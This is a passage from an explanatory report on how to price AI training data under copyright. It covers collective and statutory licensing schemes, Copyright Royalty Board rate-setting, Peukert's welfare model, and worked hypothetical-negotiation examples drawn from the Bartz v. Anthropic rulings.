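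The default matters because few rightsholders opt in or out. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, the economist Christian Peukert (2025) describes a study of LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned images. About 7 in 10,000 rightsholders had opted in to AI training, and about 2 in 100 had opted out. Nobody was offering them money, so a paid scheme would attract more, but the gap between the few who opted in and the many who did not opt out is large enough to explain why labs prefer a system that includes people by default.

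Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) argues that voluntary licences are unlikely ever to cover enough works. Independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to join a collecting body, and a lab that can sign a large publisher directly has little reason to offer such a body good terms.

### How the Copyright Royalty Board imagines a bargain

A public rate-setter needs a method for choosing the rate, and US law already has one that closely resembles the hypothetical negotiation. An internet radio station may play any released recording without permission if it pays a rate set by the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges at the Library of Congress. The statute requires the judges to choose the rates that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have negotiated.

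The board's judges look for the price in an "effectively competitive" market because they cannot simply copy one from the open market. Three companies own most popular recordings, and an on-demand service such as Spotify needs all three catalogues. None of the three risks losing the service to a competitor, so each can charge more than it could under competition. David Strickler, one of the judges, wrote about the search for a competitive price in *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing* (2025), a symposium issue of the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts.

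In December 2015 the board set rates for 2016 to 2020. SoundExchange, which collects the money for record companies and performers, wanted at least $0.0025 each time a station played a song to one listener. The broadcaster iHeartMedia proposed $0.0005.

For subscription stations, SoundExchange's expert started from what on-demand services paid the record companies. Those services charged their customers about twice as much a month as internet radio did, so he halved the rate per play to $0.0025. The judges accepted the comparison but deducted 12 per cent because the on-demand prices came from a market without effective competition, which gave a rate of $0.0022.

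For free stations that carry advertising, the judges relied on two real deals, one between the radio service Pandora and Merlin, which represents independent labels, and one between iHeartMedia and Warner. In both, the labels accepted a lower rate in return for more plays, as sellers do when they compete. The judges set the rate at $0.0017 per play, so a million plays cost $1,700 on a free service, compared with $2,200 on a paid one. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2018.

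Most of this would be familiar to a patent expert. The on-demand contracts served as comparable licences, and halving the rate adjusted for a difference between the products. The 12 per cent deduction for weak competition has no close counterpart in the Georgia-Pacific factors. The board also sets rates for a whole industry for the next five years, whereas a patent court sets a rate for one owner after the fact.

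A board that set rates for training data would have much the same evidence as a court: the News Corp, HarperCollins and Reddit deals, with all their differences. It would need to adjust for those differences only once, which would avoid a great deal of litigation, but any mistake would affect everyone.

The board could also use contracts with on-demand services, which have no statutory licence for recordings, to see what record companies charge when they are free to refuse. But if a statutory licence covered all AI training, every later contract would reflect the official rate, since no lab would pay much more than that. The next board would then rely on contracts shaped by the previous board's rate, much as patent courts can rely on licences shaped by their own past awards.

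The competition standard might also disappoint authors. A streaming service needs all three big catalogues, but a lab that has one good encyclopaedia has little need for another. An effectively competitive price for material with close substitutes could be very low.

### Schemes on offer

Collecting bodies in several countries have begun to offer training licences, mostly for new uses and not for past copying.

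The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying from books, journals and magazines, announced an opt-in licence in 2025 with the bodies that represent authors and publishers. Mondaq's *UK's Collective Licensing Initiative Aims To Harmonize AI And Copyright Law* reports that the licence would cover training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and retrieval, and that the three bodies expected it to start in the third quarter of 2025. Kluwer Copyright Blog's survey from spring 2026 still described it only as announced.

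Music societies have gone further. In September 2024, GEMA published a licensing model that asks an AI company for 30 per cent of its net income from generating music, with a minimum payment, and for a further share when people use the generated songs, for instance on streaming services. GEMA can insist on these terms more strongly since its wins in Munich against OpenAI and Suno, because a company that refuses them may face a ban in Germany.

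In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and composers, launched a licence that it describes, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog, as the world's first collective AI licence for music. Labs pay a share of revenue and some money up front. They must also use software that traces generated songs back to the works that influenced them, and the payments can only be as accurate as that tracing. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up.

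Web publishers have tried a technical standard called Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which lets a website state its terms in a file that crawlers can read. A site can allow free use with credit, or charge a subscription, a fee for each page a crawler collects, or a fee each time an AI answer draws on the page. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among RSL's early backers, and version 1.0 appeared in December 2025. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for publishers as a group, as ASCAP does for songwriters, and they can join without giving up their own deals. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, and no leading lab had promised to honour the terms when the standard launched.

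India's proposal leaves owners and labs the least choice. In December 2025 a government committee recommended that labs be allowed to train on any work they can lawfully access, and that owners have no power to refuse. Labs would pay a share of the worldwide revenue from their systems. A committee appointed by the government would set the percentage, and a single new body would collect the money. Labs that had already trained and sold their models would also owe royalties. The tech industry's association, Nasscom, dissented and asked for an exception that would let labs train without paying. The committee published the plan as a working paper for comment, and bringing it into force would require a change to the Copyright Act.

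Even a large revenue share can leave each author with little. If AI companies earned $100 billion a year and owed 5 per cent of it, the pool would be $5 billion. If the collecting body divided the pool by length, a novel that makes up seven billionths of the training text would earn about $35 a year. If it counted each word in a book ten times as heavily as a word on the web, the novel would earn slightly less than $350, because other books would gain too. The choice of weights therefore affects an author's income as much as the choice of rate.

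### The European Parliament's position

Two studies written for the European Parliament in 2025 recommended making payment a legal requirement. Nicola Lucchi's legal study proposed a remuneration right that creators could not sign away, and Peukert's economic study proposed a statutory licence. The Parliament took a different approach in its resolution on copyright and AI, which it adopted on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, 2026).

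In the resolution, the European Parliament (2026) asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, to help set up voluntary collective licences sector by sector, and says that owners must remain free to refuse and to set their own price. It opposes a worldwide training licence in return for a flat payment, but asks the Commission to look for a way to pay owners immediately for past uses where no licensing market yet existed. The resolution doesn't specify who would calculate that payment if the two sides could not agree. A hypothetical negotiation would be an obvious way to calculate it.

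For the press, the resolution comes close to the Swedish model. It suggests the law might presume that a collecting body represents publishers and journalists for AI uses unless they prefer to license individually.

Reactions were divided. *EU Parliament seeks a balance for rightsholders* (2026), from CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, welcomed the Parliament's view that a licensing market depends on exclusive rights. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) found that the Parliament had moved towards fair payment and transparency, but not decisively enough.

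The resolution isn't binding. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it is preparing a review of the EU's 2019 copyright directive and will explore new measures to help owners and labs agree on licences that respect a work's market value. It is also waiting for the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the text-and-data-mining exception in a pending case.

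### Peukert's model

Most arguments for a common rate rest only on the cost of negotiation. Peukert tries to calculate how much better off society would be under one. He compares total welfare under four policies: a free exception for training, an exception that owners can opt out of, a market in which labs need permission, and a statutory licence. Total welfare is what users gain, plus the profits of AI firms and the income of creators, minus the costs of making new works and running the system.

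The model begins with how much users value AI:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that labs may use. The exponent γ determines how much gaps in coverage reduce the value. Peukert sets it at 2.88, so losing a tenth of all works cuts the value by about a quarter. The last term accounts for works becoming less useful as they age. In it, μ compares the flow of new works with the flow needed to replace those that have gone stale. It equals 1 when the flow is sufficient and falls below 1 when creators make too little.

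AI firms sell to these users and pay a royalty, a fraction r of their sales. The price of AI is

p = A × (1 − κ) ÷ (1 − κr)

where κ measures competition between the firms, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The royalties go into a pool. After a collecting body has taken its costs, the pool pays creators to make the works they would otherwise have stopped making. The ideal royalty is just high enough to bring μ back to 1, because more money than that raises the price of AI without making it any better.

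Peukert estimated the value of AI from experiments in which researchers offered Americans money to give it up. Extended to the whole country, their answers imply that users gained about $97 billion a year beyond what they paid. He estimated US revenue at about $2.25 billion from OpenAI's 2025 sales, and chose κ = 0.988 to match both figures. For administrative costs, he used the accounts of 19 of the 163 EU collecting bodies on his list. Those 19 kept an average of 10.1 per cent of what they collected.

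| Policy | Total welfare per year |
|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Free exception | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion |
| Licensing market on the terms best for creators | $63.6 billion |

The opt-out does worse than the free exception because it leaves labs with fewer works to use and doesn't fund any new ones. The opt-out is close to current EU law.

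Total welfare does not show who gains. In the licensing market, creators keep $32.2 billion after their costs. Under the statutory licence, they receive about $2.2 billion, spend nearly all of it on making the additional works, and keep $3 million in total. Users gain $96.7 billion under the statutory licence, compared with $54.9 billion in the licensing market. An author would therefore have reason to prefer the licensing market, which Peukert ranks second. Complete Music Update (2025) observed that neither AI companies nor copyright owners supported his first choice, the statutory licence.

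### Who pays the royalty

Peukert describes the ideal royalty as modest, but in his own results creators receive $2.2 billion and AI firms keep $2.3 billion, so the royalty is roughly half of sales. He can call it modest because it takes little from the firms and is small beside the $97 billion that users gain. Under his price formula, with κ = 0.988, a royalty of one half nearly doubles the price of AI. After paying creators half of the new price, firms still keep about 99 per cent of what they charged before, so users pay almost the whole royalty. Peukert adds that in Europe, European users would pay European creators, and the mostly foreign AI companies would lose little.

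That finding depends on very strong competition. If κ were 0.5, the same royalty would raise the price by only a third, and after paying it firms would keep two-thirds of their old price on each sale. AI revenue has also grown far beyond $2.25 billion, so a much smaller percentage would now raise the same pool.

The size of the pool is the weakest number in the exercise. Peukert sets the stock of works at 404 units, derived from the demand curve, and assumes that 1.5 per cent of them go stale each month. He takes the cost of replacing one, 1.64, from a study of song production costs. Royalties have to pay for 21.4 per cent of the replacements, a figure taken from the drop in uploads on one photo site after it released pictures for AI research. Multiplying these numbers gives about 2.1, close to the $2.2 billion in his results.

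But the 1.5 per cent is a monthly rate, and the gains to users are annual. Twelve months of replacements would cost about $26 billion, which would eliminate the statutory licence's $19 billion advantage over a free exception. The unit of stock is also arbitrary, so the $26 billion figure isn't reliable either. Peukert calls his results stylised illustrations rather than policy advice, and he has put the model online so that readers can change the numbers. The model's logic is more reliable than its totals. A royalty is worthwhile if it pays for new works that users value more than the works cost to make.

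### When the authority gets the rate wrong

Any authority will miss the ideal rate, and Peukert advises setting it slightly too high because small errors upwards do much less harm than small errors downwards. Suppose the ideal royalty is 10 per cent. At 12 per cent, creators still make all the works that AI needs, and the only harm is that a few users drop out because of the higher price. That harm grows with the square of the error, so a rate of 14 per cent does about four times as much damage as 12. At 8 per cent, the pool can't pay for enough new works, so AI loses value for every user, and the harm grows in proportion to the error from the start.

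The safe range narrows if few AI firms compete, if the collecting body is expensive to run, or if new works cost a lot to make. The advice also depends on the authority knowing roughly what the right rate is. Peukert says there is little reliable evidence on how much a new work adds to a model, how quickly old ones go stale, and how creators respond to pay.

His royalty has a narrower purpose than damages in a lawsuit. It pays only for works that don't exist yet, since paying for old ones can't increase their number. An author whose novel a lab copied in 2020 would get nothing for that copying. Padilla and Prasad also justify payment by its effect on future incentives, but they reach a different conclusion about its size. They want users to pay in proportion to the value a work adds, because they think underpaying today's successful works discourages investment in the next ones.

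### Objections to taking away the right to refuse

A statutory licence takes the power to refuse from every owner, including those who object on principle. Peukert replies that an owner who withdraws ignores the harm to users, because models trained on an unrepresentative selection give biased answers. He also sees no reason to protect owners' ability to hold out for better terms, because the terms that suit creators best leave society $35 billion a year worse off than the statutory licence.

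The bias argument depends heavily on γ, which Peukert estimated from how topics are spread across the images in LAION. That spread measures variety and doesn't directly show how much worse a model performs when owners leave. Removing many owners of one kind, such as every newspaper in a small language, could do real damage, but removing a few hundred scattered novelists would do hardly any, so an opt-out for individuals would do users little harm.

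Padilla and Prasad object that compulsory licences for training data would weaken copyright owners, who already face much larger companies. They accept such licences for the patents in a phone standard, where an owner could otherwise demand an extortionate price. But they argue that a lab can turn to other text, so the law doesn't need to override a refusal. This is persuasive for books and articles with good substitutes. It is less persuasive for the many small owners, where the obstacle is the cost of finding them, though Padilla and Prasad expect them to join collecting bodies voluntarily.

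Roy Kaufman of the Copyright Clearance Center argues in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts that licences without consent are acceptable only where the market has failed. He bases this on the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only in special cases that don't conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its author.

Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that a statutory licence for training would struggle to pass that test. A licence limited to copying during training might pass, because one work among billions earns little from such use. But models sometimes reproduce their training text, as the Munich court found with song lyrics, and a lab would still need permission for that. A licence broad enough to cover the output would compete with the owners' own sales and probably fail. Many countries already have statutory licences for private copying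 or music, so the treaty leaves room for some, but a lab might pay for a licence that doesn't protect it.

Extended licensing keeps the right to refuse, but that right is hard to apply once a model has been trained. Spain published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. Kluwer Copyright Blog notes that the draft gave labs ten working days to stop using an author's work after an opt-out, without explaining how they could remove it from a finished model. A national scheme would also apply only within that country, and a lab that had already signed a deal with a publisher might pay for the same books twice.

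### Where the money would go

Critics also doubt that creators would see much of the royalty. Peukert himself cites research showing that publishers and other intermediaries keep a large share of copyright income, and that collecting societies pay little to anyone except star creators. He would rather have automated systems match works to payments, and considers collecting societies second best.

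The US internet radio licence shows that the law can prevent some of this. It gives half of the money to the owner of the recording, 45 per cent to the featured artists and 5 per cent to session musicians and backing singers, whatever the artist's contract says. Finding the right people is harder. When a new US body took over songwriters' royalties from streaming in 2021, the streaming services handed it about $424 million that they could not match to owners. Most text on the web lacks the titles and registered writers that songs have.

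In *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, Stephens reports related doubts from the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson. Samuelson says a licence for AI would have to cover every kind of content, someone would have to decide whether a lab pays once or each time it trains, and the licence would be difficult and costly to administer. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Peukert accepts that many questions about how mandatory licensing should be designed remain unanswered.

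### Political rates and antitrust limits

A government can also neglect a rate after setting it. In 1909 Congress gave American songwriters two cents for each copy of a recorded song, and it did not raise the rate until the late 1970s, when consumer prices were about six times as high. Congress has also intervened to help those who pay. After the Copyright Royalty Board raised internet radio rates in 2007, stations complained that they would have to close, and Congress passed two laws that let them negotiate lower ones. Regular reviews based on evidence reduce these problems, and the board now sets most rates for five years at a time. But AI labs and publishers would lobby hard over a single percentage worth billions of dollars.

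Voluntary collective licences avoid politically set rates but raise competition law problems, because rival owners who agree on a common price are normally fixing prices. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the US Supreme Court declined to treat joint music licences as automatically illegal, since no songwriter could sell a licence for millions of songs alone. ASCAP and BMI, the two largest US societies for songwriters, have nevertheless operated under court orders since 1941, and a federal judge can set the fee if they and a user can't agree.

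A pool can lower or raise prices, depending on what it contains. Padilla and Prasad explain that when a buyer needs every patent in a standard, separate owners can together charge more than a single monopolist would, so pooling helps the buyer. Much training data has substitutes, and pooling substitutes can hurt the buyer. If Ada and Ben sold their encyclopaedias through one body instead of competing, it could ask the lab for nearly $60 million.

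The US Copyright Office thought in its 2025 report on training that government-imposed licences would be premature, and it suggested that the Justice Department give guidance on antitrust. The orders that bind ASCAP and BMI offer a partial solution, because they leave members free to license their songs directly. If Ada kept that right, the lab could go to her when the collecting body asked for too much.

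## Which assumptions move the price

Labs and copyright owners can use the same bargaining formula and reach very different prices because they disagree about its inputs. A worked example makes these disagreements easier to compare. All its figures are invented, and it assumes that the lab needs a licence.

A lab wants to train a model on 200,000 books, about as many as the pirated collection Books3 held. It expects the model to earn $2 billion in profit and thinks the books add 5 per cent of that, so the most it would pay (M) is $100 million. The owners would accept $100 a book, so m is $20 million. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they settle halfway, at $60 million, or $300 a book. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

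| What changes | M | m | Price per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $20 million | $300 |
| One author bargains alone | $10 | $100 | No deal |
| The lab expects a profit of only $100 million | $5 million | $20 million | No deal |
| Other text recovers 80 per cent of the books' value | $20 million | $20 million | $100 |
| The lab has already trained the model, and replacing it would cost $300 million | $400 million | $20 million | $1,050 |

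The owners' share of the gain, b, affects the price less than most of these assumptions do, though nobody knows how to measure it. Raising b from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the price from $200 to $400 a book.

### One author or all the owners

Together the 200,000 books add $100 million, or $500 each on average. But a lab that already has 199,999 of them gains much less from one more, perhaps $10. An author who wants $100 can't make a deal with that lab. If she would take $5, the two would settle halfway, at $7.50.

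Labs favour assessing each work separately. Meta's expert called one book's contribution negligible, and Anthropic argued in *Bartz* that the market effect of one lost book was too small to consider. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge Alsup rejected that argument for the pirated copies, because the fair use test considers what would happen if the law allowed that kind of copying generally. Damages depend instead on what one owner lost or what one licence was worth, so the same argument could still succeed on price.

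A patent court would award a royalty even if the negotiation ended in no deal, because the statute guarantees a reasonable one. In the plywood case, Feinberg awarded the most that Georgia-Pacific would have paid, which here would be $10. As with the two encyclopaedias, the lab can't point to 199,999 other books it copied without permission. It can say it would have licensed them, but then it has to show that licences were on sale, and labs defending fair use usually say they were not.

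In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and that spring he emailed major publishers about licences for training. Alsup found that Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept up the conversations, but he let them "wither". Contracts between authors and publishers would show who held the rights, and the undisclosed terms of later deals would show what a lab paid when it bought in bulk. None of this evidence establishes whether a novelist who sues alone should get the bulk price.

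The patent doctrine of royalty stacking lets a court take account of the other owners without assuming they had formed a group. *Compensatory Damages Issues in Patent Infringement Cases* (2017), the Federal Judicial Center's handbook for US judges, notes that the number of licences a product needs may affect the price of each one. A lab that needs 200,000 licences and gains $100 million from them can't pay more than $500 for each on average without losing money. Defendants usually raise stacking to lower a royalty, but here it would also help the author, because it would replace her $10 with a share of what the lab could afford to pay all the owners.

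### When the bargaining took place

Suppose the lab copied the books two years earlier, when it expected a profit of only $100 million. Five per cent of that is $5 million, or $25 a book, but the owners still want $100. There is no deal unless the lab expects a profit of at least $400 million. With an expected profit of $1 billion the price is $175 a book, and with $10 billion it is $1,300.

Labs benefit from an early negotiation date, and patent law usually gives them one by placing the hypothetical negotiation just before the first infringement. *Integra Lifesciences I, Ltd. v. Merck KGaA* (Rader and Newman, 2003) shows how much a year can matter. The German drug company Merck had paid for research that infringed Integra's patents, on compounds that might cut off the blood supply to tumours. A jury awarded $15 million. Integra's expert had relied partly on Merck's hopes in 1995 of getting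 a drug approved, but the first infringement may have been in 1994, before Merck had those hopes. Judge Randall Rader wrote that the value of a licence in the two years could be "drastically different", and sent the question of damages back to the trial court. He also found the award hard to reconcile with the $20 million that Integra had paid in 1996 for the whole company that owned the patents. The Supreme Court later vacated the judgment on a different issue.

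The date also affects which real licences count. In the disc-drive case, the patent's owner had signed at least 29 licences between 1998 and 2003, each for a lump sum of $1 million or less. BenQ settled for $6 million in 2006, the year the owner sued Quanta, and the trial judge dated the negotiation to that year. In *LaserDynamics, Inc. v. Quanta Computer, Inc.* (2012), the Federal Circuit moved the date to 2003, when the cheaper licences were current. An early date would hurt authors in a similar way, since publishers signed nearly all the known training deals in 2023 or later.

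Labs began training on books well before then. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on about 7,000 self-published books, when it was a non-profit with no products to sell. It used two much larger book collections for GPT-3 in 2020. Meta trained its first Llama model, partly on Books3, around the start of 2023.

The order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California dates Anthropic's copying more precisely:

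| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| January or February 2021 | Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloads the 196,640 books in Books3 |
| June 2021 | Mann downloads at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen |
| July 2022 | Anthropic downloads at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror |
| March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude |
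| June 2025 | Alsup puts Claude's revenue at over $1 billion a year |

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. The $60 million in the example would have taken nearly half of that, and the LibGen books would have cost $1.5 billion at $300 each. A lab could reasonably argue that no start-up would have signed such a contract.

One of the owners' answers is that each model needs its own licence. The Federal Judicial Center says there can be more than one negotiation date when different products began infringing at different times, and Anthropic used different selections of books for different models. An author could ask for a new negotiation before each later training run, when the expected profits were larger. Anthropic would reply that a licence signed in 2021 would have covered later models as well. HarperCollins's three-year licence with Microsoft gives the author's position some support.

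Owners can also argue that the two sides would have agreed to share the risk. Suppose the lab's expected profit of $100 million was a one-in-twenty chance of earning $2 billion. The lab could promise to pay $60 million if the model succeeded and nothing if it failed. That promise costs $3 million on average, less than the $5 million the books add on average. Whether the owners would sign depends on why they want $100 a book. If they fear competition from a successful model, a failed one costs them nothing, so they need only $5 a book on average, or $1 million in total. The deal then suits both sides and pays $300 a book if the model succeeds. If they want $100 because they dislike the idea of training, a one-in-twenty chance of $300 won't persuade them.

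Patent courts allow payments that vary with sales, but the Federal Judicial Center says the form of payment should be based on evidence of what the parties would have chosen. Most of the known text deals are for fixed sums, and that evidence helps the labs.

Later events are weaker evidence. Cardozo's "book of wisdom" lets a court consider them, but the handbook warns that judges sometimes misread it as allowing all of them. The best evidence is a forecast made close to when the infringement began. In one case the handbook cites, the Federal Circuit accepted a patent owner's business plan from two months before that date. For a lab, the equivalent would be the projections it showed investors just before it copied the books. Meta's forecast of up to $1.4 trillion in revenue helps authors only if Meta had similar expectations when it began copying.

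### What else the lab could have trained on

If other text could recover 80 per cent of the books' value, the lab would lose only $20 million by giving them up. The owners want at least $20 million, so there is no gain to divide and the price is $100 a book. Any better substitute would rule out a deal. But if the lab had to spend $30 million collecting and cleaning the other text, it would pay up to $50 million for the books, and the price would rise to $175 a book.

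Alsup accepted, for the purpose of his ruling, that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books or any books at all. It would have had to spend more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples of writing, and on energy for extra training. The books saved Anthropic those extra costs, so adding them up is a direct way to estimate M. Alsup also found that Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a leading model. If Anthropic's staff compared the options in dollars, their calculation would be better evidence than any outside expert's.

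Hiring people to write new books is a real alternative only if the work is very cheap. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) assumes a writer who types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate a 70,000-word novel costs $150, and 200,000 of them cost $30 million. If the lab could do this, M would fall to $30 million and the price to $125 a book. The estimate is deliberately far too low. The same method puts the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, nearly 400 times as much. At 400 times the rate, the novels would cost $12 billion, and the lab would rather do without them.

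Text that is free to use is a more serious alternative. Kandpal and Raffel list several collections of public-domain and openly licensed writing, each with hundreds of billions to trillions of words. Under patent law, a substitute counts only if it was available to the infringer and acceptable to its customers at the time. One of the collections, the Common Pile, dates from 2025, so a lab that copied books in 2021 would have to show that it could have assembled something similar then. A court may consider whether the lab had the resources to do so.

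Patent law also departs from the bargaining formula here. In *Mars v. Coin Acceptors* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the cost of the best alternative does not legally cap the royalty, because an infringer may have reasons other than cost for not switching. So a court could find that the other text was good enough and still award more than $100 a book.

Ablation tests, which compare models trained with and without certain data, could settle much of this if the lab designs them well. Removing the books and training on what remains measures their value when there is no substitute. A fairer test would replace them with the best lawful text available at the time and spend the same amount on training. Alsup found that Anthropic had studied the effect of using more, fewer and different books, though he didn't describe the results. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing what went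 into its training mixes, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when he ruled.

### Buying and scanning books

Anthropic called its bulk buying and scanning of printed books Project Panama. Saueurs (2026) reports in *Project Panama* that the company bought the books tens of thousands at a time from used-book sellers such as Better World Books. It looked for a contractor that could scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

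The cost per book is uncertain. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year to buy and cut up millions of books. According to the Turkish news site Harici, the public documents black out the final number and the total. The rough figures suggest a cost of between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars a book. In *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (Ghaffary), law professor Deven Desai puts the average price of a book at about $20. If $20 covers both buying and scanning a book, the 200,000 books in the example would cost $4 million.

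Other companies do the same. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* followed a tracking device to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers cut up and scan books for AI training. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine*, the buyers behind large, oddly assorted orders don't try to haggle. This could mean that they value the books at far more than their second-hand price, or just that haggling over thousands of cheap books would waste time. De Vries, a Dutch bookseller who received one such request, told Fortune (2026), "I do not do bulk trade."

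A lab that buys a book for $20 owns the printed copy and may read it, resell it or destroy it. The right to make copies, which a $300 licence would cover, stays with the copyright owner. Alsup allowed Anthropic to scan the books it bought because each scan replaced a printed copy that it destroyed. Training makes many more copies. Anthropic made a working copy of each selected book, a cleaned copy and a copy converted into tokens, which it copied repeatedly during training, and Alsup assumed that the finished model held a compressed copy too. He ruled that those copies were fair use, but if another court decides that they need a licence, a lab that bought and scanned its books will need one just as much as a lab that pirated them.

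If training needs a licence, the lab has to pay for both the copy and the permission. In the example, a lab that spent $4 million on copies would be willing to pay $96 million for the licence, and the price would fall from $300 to $290 a book. A publisher that supplied clean digital files would save the lab that expense and could ask for the difference.

Buying a copy is a real alternative to pirating one. If training itself was fair use and an author could claim only a hypothetical licence fee for the file a lab took from LibGen, the lab could argue that it would never have paid more than about $20, the cost of buying and scanning the book. If the lab had bought the book second-hand, the author would have received nothing. This is partly why statutory damages, which have a $750 minimum, matter so much in the piracy cases. Alsup noted that Anthropic's later purchase of a book it had pirated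 would not excuse the piracy, though it might affect the size of the award.

### A model that already exists

A lab that has already trained its model and would have to spend $300 million to replace it would pay up to $400 million to keep it. That raises the price to $1,050 a book, of which $750 is hold-up.

An owner who could have the model destroyed would have this kind of bargaining power, but a damages award is supposed to exclude it. Bloomberg Law's *Reasonable Royalty Patent Damages* stresses the Federal Circuit's rule that the royalty must relate to the time infringement began. Even that date can be too late if a company has designed a whole product around an invention before the first infringing sale. The Federal Trade Commission therefore suggested in 2011 that courts use the date when the company chose the technology. The difference between the two dates matters less in AI, because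 a lab copies its training text before it pays for the training run.

Owners who argue for a new negotiation before each model don't gain this bargaining power either, because the lab can still leave the books out just before a training run. The later date gives owners a share of larger expected profits, but no share of what the lab would have to spend to replace an existing model.

A lab that signs a real contract while being sued over a finished model may be paying to keep the model, so an expert who uses that contract as a comparable licence could bring the hold-up back into the price. Records of the training run's cost would help correct for this. If replacing the model cost $62 million, as in the earlier estimate for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the price in the example would be $455 a book, so the correction could be anything from $155 to $750.

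### Disagreements about facts and about rules

Evidence can settle some of these assumptions, but others depend on a choice that only judges or lawmakers can make.

| Assumption | What labs tend to argue | What owners tend to argue | Fact or rule | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bargains | Each owner alone | Owners as a group, or through publishers | Rule | Publishing contracts, bulk deals |
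| Date | First copy | Before each new model | Rule, then fact | Download and training records |
| Expected profit | Small and uncertain | Large | Fact | Forecasts from that date |
| The books' share of profit | Tiny | Substantial | Fact | Ablation tests |
| Substitutes | Plentiful | Not lawful, or not ready at the time | Both | Tests with replacement text, data budgets |
| Owners' minimum | Close to nothing | High, because many would refuse | Both | Deal terms, rejected offers |
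| Form of payment | Lump sum | Share of revenue | Fact | Contracts from the period |
| Cost of replacing the model | Leave it out | Count it, in a settlement | Rule | Cost of the training run |

Suppose the two sides agree on every fact in the example. One book adds $10, all of them together add 5 per cent of profit, and the lab expected a profit of $100 million when it first copied them and $2 billion just before it trained the model that made money. A court that treats each owner separately can award up to $10. If it treats the owners as a group, it can justify about $25 using the first date, the most the lab would have paid then, or $300 using the later date. More tests on the model wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes from how the court groups the owners and which date it uses.

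### Factors that assume one owner

The Georgia-Pacific factors are a poor guide to these choices because Tenney drew them up for a dispute between two companies. Several mean little when a lab has copied from millions of people. The owners of 200,000 books have no single licensing policy (factor 4), since some would refuse to license at any price, some have already signed licenses and most have never considered it. A chatbot may compete with romance novelists as a group (factor 5), but it hardly competes with any one of them. A single book almost never has an advantage over the alternatives (factor 9), because the lab has so many others.

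Factor 1, the price the owner has already charged others, rarely helps either. The Federal Judicial Center says that an established royalty is usually the best measure of damages, but that establishing one requires repeated licences on uniform terms, accepted by enough buyers to show that the price is reasonable. Stock photographs may meet that standard, but few novelists have ever sold a training licence.

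Factor 7 covers both the life of the right and the length of the licence, but doesn't specify which should count. A US copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, while a lab may replace its model within a year, so the length of the licence matters much more.

Experts don't have to use every factor, but according to the handbook, those who rely on one must explain why it changes the royalty and roughly by how much. An expert could do that for the 200,000 books together, using factor 13 for the books' share of the profit and factor 12 for what is customary in the trade. Doing it for each book separately would cost more than the $300 the book earns.

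## What each pricing rule gives labs reason to do

When a court prices past copying, it also influences how labs get training data for their next model. A lab that expects to pay $300 a book if it loses a lawsuit will compare the price of a licence today with that amount, discounted for the chance that it never has to pay.

### Copying first and paying if caught

Suppose a licence for a book costs $300, and a court that finds infringement awards the same amount. If a lab copies the book without a licence and has a 30 per cent chance of having to pay, its expected cost is 0.3 × $300, or $90. In general, the expected cost of copying is p × r, where p is the chance of having to pay and r is the royalty. This is less than r whenever p is below 1, so even if the court sets the royalty exactly right, a lab that cares only about money has a reason to copy.

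The standard correction is to multiply the award by 1/p. With p at 0.3, the multiplier is about 3.3, which raises the award to $1,000 and returns the expected cost to $300. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied it to punitive damages in 1998.

The right multiplier depends on why the lab might escape paying. Suppose owners discover the copying and sue 75 per cent of the time, and the lab loses on fair use in 40 per cent of those cases, which gives the same 30 per cent chance of paying. If a publisher and a lab both thought there was only a 40 per cent chance that the lab needed a licence, they would agree on about $120 for one that would otherwise sell for $300. A court that corrects only for the copying owners miss would multiply $300 by 1/0.75 and award $400, so the lab's expected cost would also be $120. An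 award of $1,000 would raise that expected cost to $300, the full price of a licence the lab probably didn't need.

Neither multiplier works if nobody sues. A lawsuit costs far more than $1,000, so an author suing alone for that amount would lose money even if she won, unless the court also made the lab pay her legal fees. A lab that copies first also finds out whether its model makes money before it has to pay, and owners have little reason to sue a company whose model failed.

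Owners who registered in time can claim statutory damages, which act as a rough multiplier. The table shows the lab's expected cost per book when p is 0.3.

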